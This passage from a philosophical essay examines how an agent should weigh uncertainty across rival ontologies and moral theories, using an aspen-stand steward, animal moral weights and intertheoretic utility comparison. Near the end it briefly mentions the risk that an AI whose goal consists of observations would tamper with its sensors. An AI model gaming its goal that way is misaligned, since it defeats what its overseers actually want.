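Another approach is to reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". To apply Bayes' rule and compute the score, the agent then needs the likelihood of each observation and a value for each policy under the catch-all. It has neither, because it has no states or utility function for an ontology that it cannot describe. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, question whether a catch-all is well defined. "Everything else" is meaningful only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which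 the agent lacks. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls, arguing that an agent that thinks of a new possibility is drawing a finer distinction within what it already considered, and that standard Bayesian theory handles this well.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its list of possibilities may be incomplete. For each action, the agent estimates the probability that the outcome will surprise it and makes a best guess at how valuable the resulting change in its beliefs would be. The appeal of a novel outcome affects its choices only when the known possibilities offer a low expected payoff. This gives the catch-all a value without describing its contents. But an agent with several ontologies must also decide which ontology's units to use for the guess.

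### Adding a new ontology

Eventually someone may suggest D to the steward. Bayes' rule cannot add it to the list, because a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) proposes a rule for such cases, noting that ordinary updating only removes possibilities, whereas many discoveries add them. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever were breeding in the bowls.

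Under their rule, the agent takes credence for the new possibility from all the old ones in proportion. If P is the agent's credence before the discovery and P⁺ its credence afterwards, then for old possibilities A and B

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the steward had thought of D before any tests and given it 0.1, the credences in A and B would have fallen from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.72 and 0.18. The rule does not explain why D should get 0.1. It fixes the ratios among old possibilities but does not fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. Past observations can help set D's probability. If the steward judges that D deserved a credence of 0.05 before the ten tests, applying Bayes' rule to all three ontologies raises it to 0.60.

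Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a case that the rule cannot handle. You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being a tenant, which for you means Bob. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. If "the landlord" must stay exactly as probable as "a tenant" and exactly as probable as "Bob", the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero. It seems natural to keep "the landlord" and "Bob" equally probable and let "a tenant" become more probable than either.

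In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same, with "heads" in place of the landlord, "tails" in place of "a tenant" and "lion" in place of Bob. But now "heads" and "tails" should stay at 0.5 each, and all the credence for Stonehenge should come from "lion".

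New ontologies can be of either kind. D describes a different arrangement of roots, so its credence could reasonably come from both A and B, as the other tenant's comes from the landlord and Bob. C is another account of the arrangement in B, so its credence should come from B alone, as Stonehenge's comes from the lion. If the steward applied the proportional rule to C and gave it 0.1, the credence in separate roots would fall from 0.8 to 0.72 just because someone had thought of a new way to count stems that share roots. The agent therefore has to work out how a new ontology relates to the old ones before it moves any credence. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani by separating two such stages, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set.

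Even then, the old ratios may need to change. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion but had never thought of special relativity. Once they knew the theory, their relative confidence in the two answers changed. A finer distinction can have the same effect. Suppose you are wondering whether the foreign-language film at a cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that the difficulty of the language matters too. If you expect the owner to choose films with easy language and you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller should now seem more likely than before. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratio should hold only when the new possibilities give no evidence for one of the old ones over the other.

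### Credences without sharp numbers

The steward may have no reason to give D a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.01 or 0.2. One response is to use an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities with a lower and an upper limit. The traditional alternative is to divide credence equally. The review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues against this because someone who knows nothing about a die would assign the same probabilities as someone who knows it is fair.

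An agent with an imprecise credence applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the set. Suppose the steward is again considering only A and B, and starts with a credence in A of between 0.5 and 0.9. With k = 1, light thinning is better than cutting if the credence in A is below 5/6, so at first thinning is better for some credences in the set and cutting is better for others. After one match, the range is about 0.10 to 0.49. Thinning is now better for every credence in the set, so the steward can act without choosing a single credence. If the better policy still depended on the credence, the steward would need a further rule, such as choosing the policy with the best worst case.

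Evidence can't narrow every range. If the steward starts in complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, the match leaves the range unchanged, because some starting credences are so extreme that no single result moves them far. The same review calls it unrealistic to expect data to turn complete ignorance into a precise and reliable answer. The steward has to rule out some credences by judgement before evidence can narrow the range. The range for B and C never narrows. If C's share of the credence in shared roots starts between 0.1 and 0.5, it stays there, and the expected loss from felling 39 stems stays between 3.9 and 19.5 trees.

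Bradley and Drechsler (2013) argue in *Types of Uncertainty* that this kind of imprecision results from forcing different kinds of uncertainty into one form. An agent can convert uncertainty about what is possible into ordinary uncertainty about what is true, but that uncertainty then becomes more severe. For instance, adding a catch-all makes a list of ontologies formally complete, but the agent can give the extra entry only a vague credence. Some scientific bodies already avoid false precision. Zanetti notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities towards confidence levels from "very low" to "very high".

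DiGiovanni (2026) takes the argument further in *Cluelessness*, an essay about people who want to do the most good for everyone, across the whole universe and its future. DiGiovanni argues that their understanding of the consequences is too coarse to support even a best guess about which of two actions is better, and that they should therefore treat the actions as incomparable in how much good they do and decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

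One objection is that unknown considerations are as likely to favour one action as the other, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Another objection is that an agent with incomparable options can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. DiGiovanni answers that this argument depends on a principle about sequences of choices that is less plausible than the premises the argument is meant to overturn.

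Some decisions are still possible under this argument. DiGiovanni's criterion is whether a comparison between options changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Before the genetic test, the steward's choice between cutting and thinning depended on an arbitrary pick of credence between 0.5 and 0.9. After the match, the choice no longer depended on that pick, provided that A and B were the only candidates and k was 1.

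## Uncertainty about the facts or about one's own goals

A steward with credence 0.2 in ontology B may be unsure both how the aspens' roots are arranged and what "help the trees" means if the roots are joined. Digging can resolve only the first doubt.

The same distinction gives two ways to understand uncertainty about ontologies in general. On the factual reading, the agent has one utility function that covers every way the world might be, but does not know which one is actual. On the goal reading, the agent has several candidate utility functions and does not know which one to act on. In both cases the agent multiplies values by credences and adds the results, but only the factual reading guarantees that the values are in the same units.

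Multiplying a single utility function by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged. But if an agent adds two utility functions together, multiplying only one of them changes their relative weight in the sum, which can change the best policy.

### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics on the website Reducing Suffering, illustrates the problem with two elephants and a human who are all about to suffer a temporary pain. You can spare either the human or both elephants. Tomasik supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an outdated figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. You give credence 0.5 to the view that all three count equally and 0.5 to the view that each counts in proportion to its number of neurons.

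| | All count equally (0.5) | Count by neurons (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the elephants, if sparing the human is worth 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Sparing the human, if sparing the elephants is worth 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5/4 |

Each button appears to be 5/4 as good as the other, so whichever one you were about to press, you should press the other.

The puzzle resembles the two-envelope paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as another. You pick one, call its contents x, and reason that the other is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, for an average of 1.25x. You should therefore swap, and by the same reasoning swap back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains that one version of this argument fails because x is a unit whose size differs between the two cases. Suppose the envelopes contain $50 and $100. If x is $50, swapping gains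 $50, and if x is $100, swapping loses $50. In dollars, each envelope has an expected value of $75, so you have no reason to swap.

A fixed unit also removes the paradox about elephants, provided there is only one utility function. In another of Tomasik's examples, you can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Your utility function measures pleasure by how many neurons fire per second in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have studied human brains thoroughly, so you know that the human is worth 1. They know less about elephants, so the pair may be worth 1/2 or 2, with equal chances. The elephants' expected utility is 1.25, so creating them is the better choice. If scientists had instead measured the elephants and were unsure about the human, creating the human would be the better choice, because the evidence would be different.

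Suppose you know all the facts about both brains but have two candidate utility functions. Both give the human 1, but f_1 gives the two elephants 1/2 and f_2 gives them 2. The average again favours the elephants, by 1.25 to 1. But 1,000 · f_1 describes the same preferences as f_1, and if you use it instead, the human scores 500.5 and the elephants 251. There is no common unit here, like the dollars, to fix the scale, so the paradox returns. Michael St. Jules, another writer on animal ethics, argues that how much different animals matter is a factual question, in which case a fixed unit could still resolve the original puzzle.

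In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, Chris_Leong (2019) suggested converting doubt about utilities into doubt about outcomes. An agent that discovers apples are twice as valuable as it thought could pretend it had received twice as many. This works only if "twice as valuable" has a definite meaning. In reply, the researcher Scott Garrabrant described someone who thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's or a million times more. Setting a human's value to 1 under both hypotheses and averaging makes a human worth about two chickens, while setting a chicken's value to 1 makes a human worth about 500,000 chickens. Another contributor proposed asking how much money one would pay to save a human under each hypothesis. Garrabrant answered that this just makes the dollar the unit instead of the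 human or the chicken.

Tomasik also applies the argument to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which a universe keeps splitting into branches. Suppose our universe will split into 1,000 equal branches overnight, and an agent can produce either a benefit of 2 today or a benefit of 1 in every branch tomorrow. The agent thinks it equally likely that each branch matters as much as the original universe and that each matters a thousandth as much.

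- If the original universe has a weight of 1, acting today is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5.
- If each branch has a weight of 1, the original has a weight of either 1 or 1,000. Acting today is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,001, and waiting is worth 1,000.

Whether the agent should wait or act depends on which unit it chooses. More physics would not help it choose, because people who disagree about the unit can accept the same equations and predictions.

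### What a root survey would settle

The steward's credence of 0.2 in B could be the product of a credence of 0.4 that the roots are joined and a credence of 0.5 that, if they are, the instruction means the whole organism. The other 0.8 then consists of 0.6 for separate roots and 0.2 for joined roots with an instruction that is only about stems. The original marks still apply if each policy produces the same number of healthy stems whether or not the roots are joined. On that assumption, thinning beats cutting before any inquiry if k is above 0.8, as it did before the split.

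| What the steward finds out | Credence that the organism is what matters | When thinning beats cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | k above 0.8 |
| The roots are joined | 0.5 | k above 0.2 |
| The roots are separate | 0 | Never |
| The instruction means the organism if the roots are joined | 0.4 | k above 0.3 |
| The roots are joined and the instruction means the organism | 1 | Always |

A survey that finds joined roots raises the credence of 0.4 to 1 but leaves the 0.5 where it was. To change that number, the steward has to ask the landowner. (Whether the survey would be worth its cost is a separate question, about the value of keeping options open.)

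Suppose the landowner explains the instruction, but nobody has dug to see whether the roots are joined. The steward now knows what to do in each case: count stems if the roots are separate, and look after the organism if they are joined. The steward is unsure only about the roots but still needs k, because the landowner has supplied one utility function for each case without saying how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. The steward could combine the two functions into one by getting the landowner to say how many stems they would risk losing, if the roots are separate, for a 40% chance of saving an organism.

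An agent with rival ontologies can easily be in this position, so doubt that is entirely about facts can still leave the scale open.

The landowner may also care about both stems and organisms. Tomasik considers a similar compromise for animals, in which an animal's value is a part that depends on brain size plus a fixed amount w for being a whole organism. Someone who has settled on a value for w has one utility function and no paradox, but the paradox returns if they think w may be either 1 or an enormous number. If the part for brain size is the same under both hypotheses, the enormous w dominates the average, so brain size hardly matters. If the part for being an organism is the same under both, the hypothesis with the small w dominates, and brain size matters a good deal.

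### One goal with gaps, or several goals

De Blanc suggested an alternative to having a separate utility function for each model. Programmers could specify a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. For example, the landowner might put values on several woods of separate trees and leave the steward to work out the value of a wood with joined roots.

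Several generalisations will usually fit, so this agent also has several candidate utility functions, but they all agree on the states that the programmers valued. If at least two of those states have different utilities, rescaling one candidate would break the agreement. Doubling it, for example, would double the difference between the two states. The candidates therefore share a unit, provided there is a good reason to hold the original values fixed. De Blanc's suggestion leaves open how the agent should generalise, which is the hard part if the new states contain things that the programmers never considered.

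Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* instead gives the agent a "meta-utility function" that makes the value of an outcome depend on other facts. In its example, eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and €10 in worlds where he did not. If the agent could have a biscuit worth €9 instead, it would have a reason to study history before choosing. This agent is unsure which ordinary utility function is right, but its meta-utility function measures both in euros. The example therefore fits the factual reading, and the scale for comparing the two functions has already been chosen.

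According to Arbital, doubt about utilities works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Suppose the right utility function is U_1 if a quantum coin landed heads and U_2 if it landed tails, but an explosion has destroyed the sealed box that held the coin. An agent that thinks it can never learn the result will behave as if its utility function were 0.5 · U_1 + 0.5 · U_2, with no uncertainty. Likewise, no observation could settle the choice between ontologies B and C, so a steward who averages the two will act exactly like one who is certain that both stems and organisms matter, in fixed proportions.

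An AI that learns human preferences from examples must draw a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, much as image-recognition software draws one between cats and dogs. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that even someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains would not find a single correct boundary. He calls this kind of uncertainty "fuzziness" and doubts that Bayesian methods describe it well. If "help the trees" is fuzzy, the landowner may never have had a view about joined roots. The steward's 0.5 would then not be the probability of any fact, and the landowner, if asked, would be deciding for the first time.

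A critic of this approach objected that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal could waste vast resources on things people do not really value. Armstrong accepted that there would be some loss but thought it better than the damage an AI could do by single-mindedly pursuing a precise but wrong goal.

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed a way to average values without comparing moral theories. Carr's agent divides its credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is according to whichever theory is correct, rather than among the theories themselves. These hypotheses all concern the same quantity, so the agent can average the values they assign. Similarly, you can estimate the height of the tallest person in a room without knowing who that is.

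Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the averaging is sound if the hypotheses share a unit, but that the agent needs a reason to think they do. Imagine someone who is unsure whether to eat fish and trusts two philosophers, Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising a function F1 and a manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising F2. He is now comparing functions instead of theories, as Carr proposes, but he has no reason to think that F1 and F2 use the same unit.

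In Aboodi's other case, a diner builds both hypotheses from her conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She first assumes that it hardly matters, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, with 0 for a morally neutral act. She then assumes that it matters as much as human suffering, which lowers the value of eating the fish to −6. Avoiding it stays at −1 because the frustration of missing the meal seems equally bad to her under both assumptions. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish. Aboodi argues that the diner's comparison can be justified because she kept the same unit in mind throughout.

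A steward who took the marks for stems from a forestry manual and the marks for the organism from a botanist has no grounds for setting k to 1. Another steward might ask how many healthy stems would have to be lost to be as bad as harm to the organism, and mark every policy in lost stems. That steward has a reason to set k to 1, but only if they have a definite answer to the question.

### Whether doubt about values should affect action

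Some philosophers think that purely moral uncertainty should make no difference to what a person does. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) contrasts two people who each have credence 0.1 that what they are about to do is gravely wrong. One is a police officer who has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot. The other is a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her brother, but gives credence 0.1 to a speaker's view that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway. The officer may kill someone, whereas the father knows all the relevant facts and is unsure only about their moral importance.

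Harman's main argument concerns blame. If people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and follows it does what they ought to do, and so is blameless. But a member of the Mafia who sincerely believes that loyalty requires killing innocent people is to blame for killing them. Harman concludes that moral beliefs usually do not affect what a person ought to do, except where they are evidence about the facts. If Harman is right, the problem of comparing values between moral theories has no practical importance. Harman acknowledges that the premise about blame is controversial.

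Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar conclusion but admits that it is not intuitive. A baker who thinks that a bottle of syrup might contain arsenic should not put the syrup in a cake. A diner who has studied the arguments and is almost sure, correctly, that eating meat is permissible does nothing wrong by ordering steak. Weatherson compares the diner to a man who gets nothing out of visual art but has a colleague who thinks that appreciating beauty is part of a person's welfare. The man thinks, correctly, that his colleague is probably wrong. He could skip a free gallery visit without being irrational. His only reason to go would be a desire for welfare as such, whatever it consists of, and Weatherson finds this motive perverse. Sensible people want health, happiness and friends. Likewise, good people care about honesty and the people around them, whereas caring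 only about "doing right, whatever that is" is what the philosopher Michael Smith called moral fetishism.

Weatherson also shows that a simple principle of moral caution is self-defeating. The principle is that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a definitely permissible alternative is available. Suppose someone is certain of this principle and certain that eating vegetables is permissible, but only almost certain that eating meat is. She can deduce that eating meat is wrong, so she can no longer be almost certain that it is permissible. The principle therefore rules out the uncertainty it was meant to address.

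These arguments do not apply to much of the steward's doubt. The arrangement of the roots is a factual matter, like the cleaner behind the targets, and so is what the landowner meant, though that fact is about a person. Harman thinks a woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to believe it is the cure, is not to blame. A steward who honestly tries to understand the instruction but misreads it seems more like her than like the Mafia killer. The charge of fetishism is also unpersuasive here, because the steward's job is to try to do what the landowner meant, whatever that was.

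The arguments apply more directly to an agent that is unsure what to value for its own sake. Suppose it knows everything observable about the grove of forty stems but is unsure whether the stems or the organism matters morally. If Harman and Weatherson are right, the agent should act on the correct answer, whatever credence it gives to that answer, so it needs no scale factor. But this presupposes that there is a correct answer. If the agent's values are fuzzy in Armstrong's sense, there isn't one, and the agent still has to decide what to do about the felling.

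The choice between B and C is harder to classify. A realist about ontology would say the agent is uncertain about a non-moral fact, so Harman's view allows it to hedge. A follower of Eli Hirsch would say the agent is uncertain only about what to value, and Harman would not let that uncertainty affect the action. Whether the agent may hedge between B and C could therefore depend on a dispute in metaphysics.

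Hedden (2016) gives another reason to treat the two kinds of doubt differently. Moral truths are accessible in principle, while facts may not be. Ignorance of the facts also excuses people, but ignorance of moral truths arguably does not. This contrast does little to support ignoring doubt about ontologies. If there is a fact that decides between B and C, no observation can reveal it, and a landowner's intentions can also become inaccessible, for instance if the landowner dies.

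An agent may be unable to separate its doubts about values from its doubts about facts. In one of Harman's cases, a woman does not know what the red button in front of her does. An adviser with sound moral views tells her that pressing it is probably a minor duty but has a 10% chance of being gravely wrong. She should not press it, because the adviser's doubt suggests that the button might kill someone. Similarly, if the landowner says "spare the old stems", the steward learns something about the goal but may also suspect that the landowner knows the roots are joined.

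Podgorski (2020), in *Normative uncertainty and the dependence problem*, argues that when factual beliefs depend on moral ones, existing views on both sides of the debate over whether moral uncertainty matters have unacceptable implications, and offers a remedy available only to those who think it does matter. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It*, defends the other side, arguing that existing versions of this objection fail and that philosophers like Harman can also escape stronger versions. Whoever is right, the steward cannot assume that the two doubts are independent, so the 0.5 in the calculation has to be the credence that the instruction means the organism given that the roots are joined.

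### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

An agent that lets doubt about its goals affect its actions needs a rule for doing so, and it may be unsure which rule is right. The steward might give some credence to the rule of committing to the more likely ontology, which means cutting, and some to averaging, which means thinning when k = 1. To choose between these rules, the steward needs another rule, which is also open to doubt, and so on without end.

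Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, proves that under certain conditions the series converges, giving each action a definite rating. For example, suppose two rules rate a policy at 8 and 6, and the agent is unsure whether to give the first rating 60% of the weight or 40%. Those weights produce ratings of 7.2 and 6.8. If the agent is unsure between the same two weightings at the next level, it gets 7.04 and 6.96. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, so the ratings approach 7 without the agent having to decide which weighting is correct.

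One of Trammell's conditions is that ratings are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of their differences are meaningful. In the example, the 8 and the 6 must also be in the same units. If someone recorded the first rating as a percentage, 80 instead of 8, the series would approach 43 instead of 7. It converges either way, so the steward cannot determine what k should be from convergence alone.

Another way to stop the regress is to hold that one rule for handling moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected value, applies to every agent, even those who doubt it. Harman and Weatherson similarly think that morality itself applies to people whatever they believe about it. Someone who holds this view only about a single rule for uncertainty therefore has to explain why that rule should apply to those who doubt it when ordinary moral rules do not.

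People who build AI systems face a version of the same problem. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that existing strategies for ending the regress have designers stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to put into practice, and proposes a new strategy.

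## Fixing a common unit by a shared reference point

An agent that averages across its candidate ontologies needs scale factors, and the ontologies do not supply them. One way to find them is to choose a reference point, which is something valued in every candidate ontology, hold its value fixed and measure everything else against it. If D_i is the difference that the reference point makes to utility in ontology i, in that ontology's own units, the agent sets

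w_i = 1 / D_i.

The reference point is then worth exactly 1 in every ontology.

The steward could use the value of today's aspen stand over bare ground as the common unit. Suppose keeping the stand is worth 6 marks on the scale for stems and 5 on the scale for the organism. The scale factors are then 1/6 and 1/5, so k, the ratio of the second to the first, is 1.2. Light thinning beats cutting when k is above 0.8, so the steward should thin. How the steward records the organism's vigour no longer affects the choice. On a percentage scale the stand would be worth 50 instead of 5, but the scale factor would be ten times smaller, so the result would be the same.

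### Two ways of comparing chickens with people

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed in 2018 that the choice of reference point can decide the result. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (Michael St. Jules, 2024) examines his example, in which a donor gives credence 0.5 to the view that improving a chicken's life is worth 1% as much as improving a human's, and 0.5 to the view that it is worth nothing.

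Method A fixes a human's value at 1. A chicken is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005 on average. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens is therefore better than one that helps 1,000 people, but one that helps 100,000 chickens is worse.

Method B fixes the value of a chicken at 1. A human is then worth 100 on the first view. The second view gives a chicken no value, so to avoid dividing by zero we treat a chicken as worth a billionth of a human, which makes a human worth a billion. The average of the two values is about 500 million, so helping 1,000 people is as good as helping about 500 billion chickens. Karnofsky found method A more intuitive but had no clear principle for preferring it.

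The two methods disagree because the average of a ratio is not the inverse of the average of the inverse ratio. If X is equally likely to be either of two positive numbers a and b, then

E[X] · E[1/X] = (a + b)² / 4ab,

which is greater than 1 unless a and b are equal. Jensen's inequality extends this to every positive X that can vary. Uncertainty about a ratio therefore favours whichever item is not the unit, which is why two elephants and a human could each seem worth 5/4 of the other.

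Switching from method A to method B multiplies the first view's utilities by 100 and the second's by a billion. This gives the second, human-centred view ten million times as much relative weight, without any new information about chickens.

### Taking human experience as the unit

St. Jules defends a version of method A with an argument in four steps:

1. People value their experiences directly. A pain is as bad as it feels, whatever produces it, and learning that human brains have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion does not make it any less bad.
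2. Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain these experiences. They posit incompatible basic ingredients and disagree about which other creatures have similar experiences, but they have the same facts to explain.
3. The value of human experience can therefore stay constant across the theories. What remains uncertain is whether chickens have anything like it, and how much, which is a factual question.
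4. People understand a chicken's pain only by comparison with their own, and it may not exist at all, so it is a poor choice of unit.

St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water. Someone who thinks water is good in itself and has measured all the liquid water learns that the world contains more of a good thing than they thought, but the liquid water is worth as much as before. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced that chickens suffer concludes that the world contains more suffering than they thought, but that their own suffering is as bad as before.

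Derek Shiller uses the same idea to defend the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much welfare farmed animals are capable of compared with humans. The project combined evidence such as brain size and behaviour under several theories of what the evidence shows. Shiller argues that it can average the results because it assumes a single theory of value, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and the theories it averages over concern how to detect them. The scale is set by two fixed points, 0 for not existing as a being with welfare and 1 for the human capacity for welfare, just as two known temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

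Tomasik thinks that much of the doubt about small brains is moral, so any average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. He would rather allocate resources through bargaining between a view that values a chicken at 2/3 of a human and one that values it at 1/10. The disagreement depends on whether there is a fact about how a chicken's pain compares with a person's. Shiller accepts that there may be no such fact, only a decision about how to classify an animal's states, but he says this would be a fault in the project's aims rather than its method.

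### Aliens and an unfeeling robot

If humans may fix their own experience at 1, so may intelligent aliens. Suppose both think an alien's suffering is equally likely to matter twice as much as a human's or half as much. Each group will then give priority to the other.

In a comment on St. Jules's essay, a reader illustrated the problem with this using two charity researchers. They agree that mosquito nets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming pills or half as good. One studies nets, learns how good they are, treats that value as fixed and switches to deworming. The other studies deworming and switches to nets for the same reason. Each gives up expertise that made their work 10% more effective, and both could have predicted that they would switch.

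The usual remedy for money in envelopes is a prior over the possible amounts, so that finding $100 in one envelope changes the odds that the other holds $50 or $200. The reader suggested a similar prior over how much suffering one should have expected to feel. St. Jules doubts that anyone could construct one without choosing a scale arbitrarily. He also replies that humans and aliens cannot yet share what their experiences are like, so they may reasonably disagree and could trade favours to avoid the waste.

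Another reader questioned whether experience fixes the scale at all. A robot that feels nothing could still work out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. But if God told it that a stubbed toe measures −1 on the true scale of welfare, or −0.001, neither number would surprise it. The reader argued that every theory of welfare is similar, in that it gives ratios but not the absolute scale. For example, one theory might make welfare proportional to the number of neurons and another to the square of that number. There may be good reason to think that humans have far more welfare on the second theory, and stubbing a toe is no evidence against this. The agent must therefore estimate how much more. After that, human units and chicken units lead to the same decision.

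St. Jules answers that people are not in the robot's position, because they understand all welfare by comparison with their own. This reply is less helpful to an agent acting on someone else's goal. The case for k = 1.2 depends on how the landowner feels about the wood, not how the steward does. If the landowner loved this particular wood before anyone wondered about its roots, its value can stay constant while the theories about it change. But if the landowner loves trees and values the wood for containing forty of them, its value depends on which ontology is correct, and the steward has no reason to hold it fixed.

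### Several reference points, or none

Ontologies A and B share more than the stand. Suppose a drought would mean a loss of 2 marks on the scale for stems and 4 on the scale for the organism. With the drought as the reference point, k is 0.5 and the steward should cut. No value of k can equalize both the value of the stand and the loss from a drought across A and B, because saving the stand is worth as much as preventing 3 droughts in A but only 1.25 in B.

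St. Jules accepts that human experience raises the same difficulty. Someone may be unsure how much a certain pain matters compared with a certain frustrated desire, and the result will again depend on which of the two they fix. He proposes doing the whole calculation separately for each reference point. If the agent knows the ratio between two reference points, it can add their results. Otherwise it has to combine the results by a method that needs no common unit, such as bargaining.

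The separate calculations may still agree. Let H and C be the values of a human and a chicken relative to some reference point. Suppose that for every positive number x,

P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ 0.5 · P(H ≥ x).

For any value the human might have, the chicken is at least half as likely to have a hundredth of that value. The chicken's expected value is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times the human's, whichever reference point the agent used. St. Jules argues that the main reasons for protecting humans, from the badness of pain to rights and duties, plausibly meet a condition of this kind. Similarly, if every plausible reference point puts k above 0.8, the steward should thin and does not have to choose one.

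A reference point may also be missing from some ontologies. Realists about phenomenal consciousness think that experiences have private qualities that nobody can fully describe, while illusionists think that experiences only seem to have them. If pain is bad because of those qualities, the illusionist's ontology contains nothing whose badness the agent could hold fixed. The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed a neutral description that covers whatever properties of experiences lead people to judge that experiences have such qualities. Both sides agree that those properties exist. But St. Jules doubts that they provide common ground, since a realist may care about the qualities themselves and not about what makes people report them. He is more confident about comparing one realist theory with another, or one illusionist theory with another.

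An ontology in which the reference point has almost no value dominates the score, because w_i grows without limit as D_i approaches zero. If the stand were worth only 0.05 marks in ontology B, k would be 120. A good reference point therefore has to be important relative to whatever else is at stake in each ontology.

### Money, observations and points of agreement

Money seems a natural reference point because an agent can spend it on almost anything. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares methods based on the spread of each theory's utilities. In a comment on it, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory. This could go badly wrong with a theory on which dollars hardly matter, so he proposed using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small slice of everything the agent owns. One reply was that the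 value of a dollar reflects only small changes from the present, so two very similar utility functions could get very different weights. Christiano answered that most real decisions are about small changes.

Christiano later noticed that he had made a sign error by assuming that a theory loses weight as the agent spends more on it, when in fact it gains weight. For example, suppose an agent has $100 to divide between two theories, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Utility under each theory is the logarithm of the dollars spent on it. If the agent starts from an equal split, an extra dollar is worth 1/50 under both theories, so the scale factors are equal and the best split is $60 and $40. At that split, an extra dollar is worth 1/60 under the first theory and 1/40 under the second, so the scale factors become 60 and 40, and the best split becomes about $69 and $31. After ten rounds, the second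 theory gets less than $2. Christiano concluded that the method was still reasonable for learning a person's values but not for moral uncertainty. The agent could prevent these repeated shifts by setting the scale factors once and keeping them, but they would then depend on how it happened to be spending its money at the start.

Every candidate ontology includes observations, so the steward could give the sight of a green canopy the same value in A and B. But if the steward values that sight only as a sign of a healthy wood, fixing its value amounts to decreeing that forty healthy trees in A are worth one healthy organism in B. A goal that consisted entirely of observations would remove the problem of units, but it would bring back the risk of sensor tampering that Hibbard wanted to avoid.

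Philosophers have also looked for choices on which moral theories agree. Andrew Sepielli proposed, but later withdrew, the idea that if two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, those differences are equally large on both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose a utilitarian theory adds up years of life, and a prioritarian one adds up the square roots of people's years, so that extra years matter more for those who have had fewer. Annie and Betty are both 16, and saving either would give her nine more years. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so they agree on the ratio. Saving each girl adds 9 units on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, so the proposal implies that one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie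 and Betty are 64 instead, the prioritarian amount is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, which implies that one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

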